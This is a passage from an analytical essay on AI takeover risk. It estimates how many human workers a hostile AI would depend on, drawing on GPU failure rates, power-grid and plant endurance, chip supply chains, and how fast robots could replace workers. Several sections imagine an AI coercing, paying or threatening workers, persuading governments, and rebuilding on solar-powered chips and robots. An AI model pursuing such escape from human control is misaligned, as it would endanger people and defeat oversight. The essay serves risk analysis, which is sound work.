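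Hardware failures often interrupt large AI training jobs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work. It had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, and hardware problems caused 78 percent of them. The paper estimates a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. Training normally needs all the chips to work in step, so one failure can stop the whole job.

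Most of these failures did not need a technician straight away, since software could remove the bad server and restart the job. The exceptions were errors that corrupted the calculations. Engineers traced 37 such interruptions to seven servers, and finding the cause took from several hours to several days.

Chip failures disrupt running a finished model less than training one, because copies on separate chips can keep working when one chip fails. The need for human workers then depends on how many failures require hands-on repair, and the evidence on this varies a lot. Restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 percent of failures at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs, according to *Leto* (2026). Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) lists 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs. Ten produced error codes whose standard remedy is a restart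 or reset, which software can usually do.

*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the supplier. If every failure permanently disabled a machine, 54 to 78 percent of the machines would still work after a year without repairs, and 29 to 62 percent after two years. This estimate is probably too pessimistic about the servers, but it leaves out the pumps and electrical equipment, where a fault can stop a whole building.

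In 2018 Microsoft tested how servers would run with nobody able to reach them, by sealing 864 of them in a steel cylinder and lowering it 117 feet to the seabed off Scotland. The cylinder was designed to run for up to five years without maintenance. Over two years its servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land, according to Microsoft's *Project Natick*. The engineers think this was because the cylinder was filled with dry nitrogen and nobody was there to bump into the equipment. But it drew only 240 kilowatts, less than an 800th of the power of Abilene's computers, and people on shore ran the grid that supplied it.

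The chips themselves should last for years. AI Impacts, a research group, puts the lifetime of GPUs at five to seven years. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the claim that they last three years at most to an anonymous Google employee who was apparently paid to answer an investor's questions. In the Titan supercomputer, more than 95 percent of the best-cooled GPUs still worked after three years. Fortune (2025) reported that Google was running seven- and eight-year-old AI chips at full capacity.

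### The power supply

Electricity would fail much sooner. *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* estimates how long each type of power plant would last. Una, a power engineer, wrote it some twenty years ago in reply to a newspaper column's reader. The estimates are informal guesses, but they draw on many months in control rooms.

| Plant | With nobody there | With warning and a reduced crew |
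|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours | 45 to 60 days on the coal already there, or over six months at lower output |
| Natural gas | 1 to 3 days, while the pipeline keeps its pressure | Little or no gas in storage at most plants |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A year or more, until it needs new fuel |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Until an essential part wears out |

The grid would probably fail before many of these plants had problems of their own. Electricity supply has to match demand from moment to moment, so one plant shutting down can cause others to shut down. In August 2003, more than 265 North American plants shut down within hours even though operators were trying to contain the problem. Una guessed that most of the United States and Canada would lose power within 24 hours if nobody was at work. Most diesel backup generators would stop within a day or two if nobody refilled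 and serviced them, according to National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013).

These estimates are old, and coal now supplies a much smaller share of American electricity. They also assume an empty control room. A coal plant needs an operator to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours, and an AI with access to the plant's computers could handle many of those alarms. It could also cut power to homes and offices to make the fuel last longer. But without robots or willing people, it couldn't replace a leaking valve or drive the bulldozers that feed coal to the conveyor.

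Grid control rooms need few people. On March 23, 2020, 37 volunteers moved into trailers at the two control centers of New York's grid operator, NYISO, to avoid catching COVID-19, and stayed for eight weeks. NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026) lists 31 grid operators, two managers, two facilities staff and two caterers. Only seven were on duty at a time, serving nearly 20 million New Yorkers, according to Daily Energy Insider's *In isolation, NYISO volunteers work to keep power running*.

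The 37 operators would be hard to replace at short notice. The job takes months of training, and many operators used to run submarine reactors or direct air traffic, according to Greentech Media's *New York’s Coronavirus Threat Pushes Grid Operators to Work and Live*. The 37 could keep the power on only because thousands of other people were still running power plants, repairing lines and delivering fuel.

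A partial walkout could also stop some of these services. *Models for managing the impact of an epidemic* (2015) reports that water treatment plants need about 90 percent of their staff, and that refineries would have to shut down if they lost 30 percent. According to EUCI's *NRC to grant waivers for work hour limits at nuclear units*, the American nuclear regulator warned in 2020 that it would close any plant that could not staff its shifts properly. A hostile AI would presumably ignore the regulator, but it would still have to refuel the reactors. American plants refuel every 18 to 24 months, as Power Magazine's *Planning Is Key to Successful Nuclear Refueling Outages* explains, and the work takes many specialists several weeks.

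Firm numbers are scarce because researchers have mostly studied what storms and hackers do to power equipment. *Data-driven Operation of the Resilient Electric Grid* (2020) criticizes them for assuming that workers will be available.

### Chip factories and mines

If every chip worker in the world walked out, the existing chips would keep running, but the AI would lose its supply of replacements and its ability to grow. It would start with a large stock, since companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

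A hostile AI would struggle to make more chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, uses diamond saws from Japan, sand from Brazil and North Carolina, and circuit-printing machines from a single Dutch company, according to the Society for Linguistic Anthropology's *Pay No Attention to Those Engineers Behind the Curtain* (2025). Globaia has mapped 109 stages in AI's physical supply chain, across 15 countries. At 32 of those stages, one company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

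The workers who would be hardest to replace are mostly not the ones an AI would need first. An AI that lost its human workers might need someone to deliver coal by the next day, but it could go years without a lithography engineer.

### Has anybody counted these workers?

Cotra says her figure of tens of millions is a guess. In her debate with Lee, she asked for somebody to map the whole chain and work out how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. Nobody seems to have published such a count. Globaia's map shows stages and sites but doesn't count workers.

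The closest thing to a count of the workers an AI would depend on is one that American officials requested in 2006 to decide who should get vaccines first in a pandemic. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), whose members came mostly from business and the emergency services, asked each essential industry how many critical workers it had. NIAC's *The Prioritization of Critical Infrastructure for a Pandemic Outbreak* (2007) puts the total at nearly 17 million, with more than 12 million of them in the top tier. The total was roughly one in nine of the Americans then at work. In the same report, most industries, including the electricity industry itself, listed electricity among their top needs.

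But the council counted the people who keep a country going, including nurses, bank staff and food workers, and it left out workers in other countries. An AI would need nurses only indirectly, because the people who run its power plants need them.

The data centers account for very little of Cotra's total. The world's AI chips, equivalent to 20 million H100s, would fill about 78 sites like Abilene. At 600 staff each, those sites would employ about 47,000 people. Most data centers are smaller and need more people per chip, but even ten times as many workers would total less than half a million. If Cotra is roughly right, almost everybody the AI depends on works somewhere else. The total depends heavily on whether one counts only workers such as power plant mechanics, or also the farmers and truck drivers who supply their food.

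### Three thresholds

In her essay for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra separates keeping an AI powered from making more copies of it. For a walkout, it also helps to split the first into keeping a few copies running and keeping all of them running, which gives three thresholds.

1. **Keeping some copies running.** The AI needs one or a few working sites and can abandon the rest.
2. **Keeping the whole system running.** It needs power and repairs at all its sites, and eventually new chips to replace the ones that wear out.
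3. **Growing.** It also needs new data centers, power stations, factories and mines.

The first threshold needs far fewer people because the AI can choose its best site and take spare parts from closed data centers. It would not need a chip factory for years. A site like Abilene, which has its own gas plant, would need a few hundred staff plus the people who keep gas flowing through one pipeline. With solar panels and batteries, it could do without the pipeline. A few hundred to a few thousand people might be enough, although this is a rough guess and nobody has tried it.

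Abilene alone could run about 250 to 500 copies of the very large model that Shulman imagined, if each copy needs 500 to 1,000 chips. It could run many more copies of a smaller model.

A walkout that removed 99 percent of the workers could therefore still leave the AI with enough people, if they were in the right places and had the right skills. Cotra similarly argues that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of defectors or coerced workers could determine whether a takeover succeeds. But defenders can find and cut off a single site much more easily than a worldwide network.

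Keeping the whole system running is much harder. At IBM's failure rates, a stock of 20 million H100s would have hardware faults affecting the equivalent of 400,000 to 1 million chips every month. Software could fix some of these faults, but the AI would still need technicians in many countries, a working power grid in each one and, before long, the chip industry.

An AI would need more people to grow than to keep running. Meta has about 5,000 workers building its Louisiana site, which 500 will run, not counting the people who make the chips and turbines. Cotra notes that an AI could grow for a while without any of these workers by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. She expects those gains to run out eventually.

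### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

Cotra and Lee debated something close to the third threshold, with no humans left at all. Cotra expects AI to reach it within ten years and thinks it might take only five. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10 percent chance that AI gets there within 20 years and a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never does.

Lee and Cotra disagree first about robots' bodies. Lee points out that human hands have many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Robots can already dance, but picking something up without crushing it is much harder for them. Cotra suspects that robots' brains limit them more than their bodies do, in which case better AI could quickly make existing designs useful. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, though existing machines might first need bigger knobs.

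Lee worries even more about repairs. A person can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need fixing after a few days. He has also seen a simpler robot spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver lunches on a university campus. They worked well, but they are still uncommon. This is decent evidence about how quickly companies that have to make a profit adopt robots, but a desperate AI could accept robots that no business would buy, as long as it could keep enough of them working.

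Other jobs are scattered around the world, such as climbing a telephone pole, crawling under a building to connect a cable, or dealing with a jammed machine at a particular mine in Chile. Lee expects robots to do 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and people to do the rest. Cotra asked whether millions of robots could sustain a large AI population with the help of only thousands of people. Lee said no, because these jobs are too spread out for a few thousand people to cover. He didn't know whether it would take millions of people or hundreds of millions.

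Lee seems right about the whole system, because the chip supply chain runs through so many countries. His argument is much weaker for an AI whose only goal is to keep some copies of itself running, because it could do without the mine in Chile for years.

Their last big disagreement is over tacit knowledge, the skills that workers have but nobody has written down. Lee imagines every semiconductor worker disappearing while the machines and textbooks remain, and thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AIs on many of these skills, because automating chip production would be so profitable. She adds that a capable enough AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

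AI Impacts also argues that an AI could not be sure of its skills without practicing them, and that people would notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than one lying about its goals. This argument is less reassuring if companies automate the factories themselves, since the AI would then practice openly and with their approval.

### Could an AI rebuild from a few solar-powered chips?

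Some people who debate AI risk online think this overstates how much an AI needs. They imagine that everyone dies at once, leaving one AI about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots collect another chip and panel to run a second AI, then build a third robot from scrap. Solar panels last about 30 years, unused chips may last for decades, and both are plentiful. Robots that students have built for about $20,000 can already vacuum and cook a meal under remote control.

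The AI would eventually need new chips, but it would not have to make them quickly. It could also use a simpler method than today's factories do, such as drawing circuits with electron beams. This method is far too slow for commercial production, but an AI with no competitors could make up for this by filling square miles of warehouses with the machines.

The skeptics reply that robots and chips depend on a vast industrial economy. Without it, they say, the grid would fail within days and the generators within weeks or months, well before the AI could build replacements. One skeptic eventually accepted that an AI running on its own solar panels could avoid that problem and rebuild, though slowly and with difficulty. Elsewhere, the same skeptic estimated that rebuilding would take 300 to 3,000 years if AI had not automated the economy first. Another participant doubted that an AI could easily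 survive for more than a few years, even with 10,000 robots.

So the two sides were partly talking about different power supplies. The scenario that favors the AI also assumes that one chip can run a highly intelligent model. Abilene's computers use about 0.8 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing, while a 400-watt solar panel might average 80 watts over day and night. One chip would therefore need about ten panels and a good battery. Shulman's very large model would need 5,000 to 10,000 panels, not counting power for cooling. That is a small solar farm, which two robots might struggle to maintain.

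This scenario also assumes that everyone is dead, which matters a great deal because an AI with the planet to itself could spend a century learning to make chips. If workers walked out instead, people would still own the solar panels, and the AI would have to rebuild while they were looking for it.

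## How quickly could robots replace the missing workers?

An AI that lost its human workers could try to replace them with robots, but there are not many yet. Factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Denain and Rivière. That is fewer than one for every thousand workers, if Cotra's guess of tens of millions is right. Humanoids have arms and roughly human proportions, so they can in principle use tools and workplaces designed for people.

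Factories make other kinds of robot in much larger numbers.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, and robotic arms are usually bolted to one spot in a factory. An AI could use the arms for work that arrives on a conveyor, but it would need more mobile robots to replace a pump or climb a pole. Most estimates therefore concern humanoids, which could do the widest range of jobs.

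### Production in 2026

Humanoid production kept growing quickly in 2026. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year. According to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), Counterpoint counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, about as many as in all of 2025. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 for the year, roughly three times the 2025 total, which would mean shipments doubled about every seven months.

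Other counts of humanoid robot shipments differ a lot. For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports about 19,100 worldwide, and Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports nearly 25,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites an industry report that counts more than 40,000 from China alone, presumably because it uses a broader definition. These counts put China's share of global shipments between 78 and 97 percent.

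Few of these robots do a worker's job. Counterpoint found that over 60 percent went into entertainment, research and collecting training data. Only 13 percent went into manufacturing and 5 percent into logistics, or about 4,000 robots in six months. Setting them up also takes time. The Chinese company AgiBot took about four months to get its first factory workstation running, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Each later copy took only one or two weeks, so the delay may matter much less once a robot has learned a job that exists in many factories.

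Manufacturers' own forecasts may be unreliable. AgiBot expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, but by September it had made only 20,000 humanoids in total, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Unless the forecast included other kinds of robot, the company will almost certainly miss it.

Tesla has the largest plans. In September it was building several hundred Optimus humanoids a week, but the robots' hands broke, their AI could not generalize, and suppliers could not keep up, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in October that customers might get their first robots in 2027, according to *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026).

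Musk expects large-scale production of Tesla's Optimus robot around the end of 2027, and the California line is meant to reach a million robots a year, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). Tesla also began building a robot factory in Texas in March 2026. By September it had put up most of the steel frame, and it eventually wants to make 10 million robots a year there, according to Zhou's *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (2026). In 2025 the company shipped a few hundred humanoids at most, according to figures in Fortune (2026).

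IDC (2026), another market research firm, expects the whole industry to ship just over 510,000 humanoid robots in 2030. That forecast assumes ordinary customers and budgets, so it is a reasonable guide to how many robots an AI might find available if nobody had rushed to build more.

### Factories and gearboxes

Denain and Rivière asked how much faster production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Even with almost unlimited money, manufacturers would have to build factories and find parts.

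Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China could do so about as fast. In the United States, converting a car plant to make robots might take 6 to 10 months, much less time than building a new plant. In either country, robot output could not rise much above its existing trend until the new production lines opened.

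Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière base this estimate on RoboFab, where Agility plans to make 10,000 humanoids a year in 70,000 square feet, and they cut that target by 40 percent to be safe. RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so the estimate depends heavily on Agility's plan, though car plants do make a similar number of vehicles in the same space.

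The scarcest parts are precision gearboxes, called reducers. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, and a reducer trades some of that speed for enough force to lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Suppliers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, which are used in load-bearing joints such as the thighs, and about 2 million cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. At six planetary and four cycloidal reducers per robot, either supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

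That limit is about eight times the rate at which companies shipped humanoids in the third quarter of 2026. It also assumes that humanoid makers get all the reducers, leaving none for other products such as robotic arms. A robot with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers, which would cut the limit to about 170,000 robots a year. Simple grippers would probably be enough for moving boxes or light factory work.

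Reducers are easier to make than computer chips because they don't need clean rooms and their tolerances are in micrometers, not nanometers. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to grow at least fourfold by 2030 under current plans. They think it could grow 10- to 30-fold after a demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

Their forecast assumes the shock comes at the end of 2027. They think that three years later, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. Making 5 to 10 million is plausible if suppliers expand aggressively and several waves of factories open on time, while anything above 15 million would require unusual luck and fairly simple robots. Their wartime comparisons had suggested 10 to 30 million, but the lower forecast seems more believable because companies would spend much of the first year building factories.

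### Two estimates of how fast robots could multiply

Denain and Rivière mostly left out robots that help build more robots. If robots could do all the work in the mines, parts factories and assembly plants, each doubling of their number would also double the labor available for the next doubling. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar used two methods to estimate how fast this could go, assuming today's machines but plenty of cheap AI to control them.

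The first route compares what factories produce in a year with what they are worth. A $1 billion factory that makes $1 billion of new equipment a year produces enough to double itself in one year. In 2022, American manufacturers added value equal to a little under half of their physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. Paying for labor and building plants in a hurry would lengthen that, while running day and night would shorten it. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut it by a further factor of two to four, and their final estimate is about a year or less.

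The second route asks how long a robot would take to pay for itself:

1. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year.
2. A robot that works day and night does three times as many hours, and Davidson and Hadshar assume that a skilled AI makes it twice as productive per hour. Its work is then worth about $240,000 a year.
3. If the robot costs $100,000, it earns back its price in five months.

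Five months is too short, because a robot's price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. Doubling the number of robots every few months would require building new factories at the same pace, and rushed construction is expensive. For these reasons, Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to between one and two years, then lower it to about one year because AI would replace expensive engineers and managers. They trust this method less than the first.

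Both routes use prices to measure something physical, which works poorly if a crucial part is not for sale at any price. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note. In the real world, as opposed to their hypothetical case, they tentatively expect the first doublings to take a few years, compared with six years for the last doubling of the world's robots.

The robot population could grow faster later as robots became cheaper to make. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the population would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

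### A model of the whole economy

A doubling time for robots is little help in judging whether there would be enough steel or electricity for them. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses a model that includes both. The model draws on the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminum. Companion tables record what equipment each industry owns.

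Binder modeled an economy in which robots and computer chips replace every human worker, and the economy has to make those robots and chips too. He then looked for the fastest rate at which all the necessary industries could grow together. The economy would double roughly once a year if it reinvested everything it made, and every 20 months if it reinvested half. The price of robots has little effect on these doubling times, because robots and chips make up a small share of total output.

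Today's economy could not start growing at that rate, because it makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal. A second version of the model follows the shift from today's mix of industries to the fast-growing one while keeping consumption at its current level. Energy output is probably the best single measure of progress, because everything else needs energy and power plants take a lot of capital to build.

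| Assumptions | Years until energy output doubles | Quadruples | Grows eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot labor is free, machines run their current hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and chips have a cost, machines run their current hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and chips have a cost, machines run day and night | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Longer operating hours help much more than cheaper robots do. In the table, a new factory or power plant starts working as soon as it is paid for, which is unrealistic. With construction delays and realistic saving, energy output takes about 4 to 5 years to double even if machines run day and night. Tearing down existing buildings and machines for parts would save a few months at most, partly because so much of the economy's capital is housing.

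In the model, the number of robots grows faster than energy. If there are no construction delays and machines run around the clock, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

Binder assumes American production methods from 2017, which companies chose when labor was expensive. If workers cost almost nothing, it would make sense to build cheaper machines that wear out sooner and to leave out the offices. Some steel mills of the 1940s would be a better model than modern ones, because they used more workers and less equipment. With changes like these, the doubling time at full speed falls to between four and eight months, though some of the savings are quite uncertain.

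An AI that only wants to keep some copies of itself running would not need any of this growth. The 4 to 5 years are most relevant to an AI that wants to replace the whole industrial economy.

### Much faster guesses

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, has offered far bolder estimates, which he called wild guesses. If people built humanoids as urgently as they built aircraft in World War II, he thinks production might rise tenfold a year at first, from 10,000 a year to a billion in about five years. If superintelligent AIs directed the work and governments waived their rules, he thinks production could reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence.

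A billion robots a year would be about one for every eight people on Earth. To reach that rate within a year from the present reducer limit of 500,000, production would have to double 11 times, or about every five weeks. Synthetic rubber production, the fastest-growing of the wartime cases in Epoch AI's comparison, doubled roughly every five months.

Kokotajlo's best argument is that carmakers already use batteries, motors, sensors and sheet metal in enormous quantities. If weight were the only limit, the world's car factories could make roughly a billion robots a year. But a robot has far more motors and joints for its weight than a car does, and batteries for a billion robots might take ten times as much lithium as the world now mines. A superintelligence might find ways around such limits, but nobody knows how quickly. Kokotajlo's number is a useful reminder that the other estimates are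 based on ordinary engineering.

Living things show that much faster copying is physically possible. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks, according to Forethought. Davidson and Hadshar think very small machines might eventually double in days or weeks. One engineer estimates that more conventional machinery could double in about five weeks if a whole machine shop were shrunk to a quarter or a fifth of its normal size. Most processes speed up as the parts get smaller, but ovens and electric motors don't.

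Nobody has built a machine shop like this or an organism that can make machines. If an AI built either one, reducers and car plants would no longer matter much, and an industry might start in a single hidden building. The AI would first need laboratories, materials and a lot of trial and error, and people would have to run its experiments until it had robots.

### A worked example

Suppose factories make P robots a year now and their output doubles every d years. After t years they will have built this many in total:

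P × (d / ln 2) × (2^(t/d) − 1)

The formula adds up output that grows smoothly from P, and ln 2 is about 0.693. If P is 16,000 and d is half a year, close to where the industry was in 2025, the first two terms multiply to about 11,500. For the total to reach 10 million robots, the last bracket must be about 866, which takes 9.8 doublings, or 4.9 years.

| Starting output | 10,000 robots, doubling every 6 months | 10,000 robots, doubling every year | 10 million robots, doubling every 6 months | 10 million robots, doubling every year |
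|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 a year | 0.45 years | 0.52 years | 4.9 years | 8.8 years |
| 64,000 a year | 0.14 years | 0.15 years | 3.9 years | 6.8 years |
| 500,000 a year | About a week | About a week | 2.4 years | 3.9 years |

The middle row uses the pace of the third quarter of 2026, and the bottom row uses the reducer limit. For 10,000 robots, the starting output matters far more than the growth rate. An AI that needed only a few thousand workers at one site could get enough robots in months, or in days if the industry was large. Growth matters a great deal for 10 million robots. An error in the estimated number of workers matters less than one might expect, because needing twice as many robots adds only about one doubling time.

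The formula can also estimate how many robots Epoch AI's forecast implies. If output grew smoothly from 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027 to between 5 and 10 million a year three years later, factories would build roughly 4.5 to 7.5 million over those three years. They would probably build fewer, because output would hardly rise while the first new factories were under construction.

The calculation omits several things:

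- **Breakdowns:** Suppose robots fail at random and last a year on average. If output doubled every six months, about 58 percent of all the robots ever built would be working at any time. If it doubled every year, only 41 percent would be. Fast growth hides poor reliability because most of the robots are new.
- **Longer hours:** A robot that works day and night might do the work of three people. Ten million workers would then need only about 3.3 million robots, which saves roughly one and a half doublings.
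- **Tasks that robots can't do yet:** If no robot can replace a leaking valve, building a million more of them doesn't help.

The last omission is the most serious. According to Counterpoint, companies shipped more than 50,000 humanoid robots between the start of 2025 and September 2026, more than five times the 10,000 in the example. Yet these robots could not keep a data center and its gas supply running, because most of them perform, guide visitors or collect data, and their owners are spread across many cities.

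### Who would build the robots?

All these estimates rely on willing workers, open trade or an economy that is already automated. An AI that people knew was hostile could not count on willing workers or open trade, and it would have an automated economy only if somebody had already built one.

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. To make 10 million humanoids a year, companies would need about 40,000 people to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to operate them. Those figures leave out the people who make the reducers, motors, steel and electricity. The AI would have to recruit all these people just after its existing workers had walked out.

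The other estimates also depend on people at the start, though less obviously. Binder thinks more people might move into factory work in the early years, because investors would pay so much for machinery and construction. His model also assumes that existing foreign trade continues. Davidson and Hadshar expect people to help make the first robots and to provide existing factories. Kokotajlo imagines governments waiving their rules, perhaps because the AI has persuaded them to. Persuading them might be fairly easy for an AI people trusted, but it would be much harder for one they knew to be hostile.

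China makes most of the world's humanoid robots, so a walkout there alone could stop most production. If China refused to export parts, robot factories elsewhere would also struggle, including Tesla's, which has been looking at Chinese suppliers. But if the AI kept China's cooperation and lost everyone else's, it would still have most of the industry.

A walkout would make output in the worked example fall instead of double. If it cut production from 64,000 robots a year to 6,400 and prevented further growth, the AI would wait about 19 months for 10,000 robots and more than 1,500 years for ten million.

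The AI might avoid this by paying or threatening enough people to stay. Keeping 120,000 workers at the assembly plants could be possible, since a large carmaker employs more than twice that many. Keeping the suppliers running would be harder, because the AI would need to retain the right people at many companies, and losing one maker of planetary reducers could hold up several factories.

The objection fails if enough automated capacity already exists when the AI is discovered. At Epoch AI's ratios, factories that make 500,000 humanoids a year need about 2,000 to 6,000 operating staff. If the robots could do those jobs, less than a week's output could staff the plants. The AI would then depend on people only for parts, materials and power, and it could delay some of that dependence by stockpiling. Half a year's supply of the scarcest reducers would be enough for about 250,000 humanoids, many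 more than the AI would need to keep a few copies of itself running.

Companies have good commercial reasons to automate these factories themselves. Tesla and the American robot maker Figure AI both plan production lines on which robots help build robots, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Counterpoint expects logistics, manufacturing and the car industry to take 72 percent of new humanoids in 2027. That looks optimistic, given their much smaller share in the first half of 2026. If it happened, though, many more robots would already be working in places where they would be useful to an AI.

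Partial automation would help a hostile AI less than it helps an ordinary company. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. But if the workers walked out, that one task could stop the whole production line. The AI would need far fewer people to restart the line than it would have without automation, so the small group of defectors that Cotra worries about might be enough.
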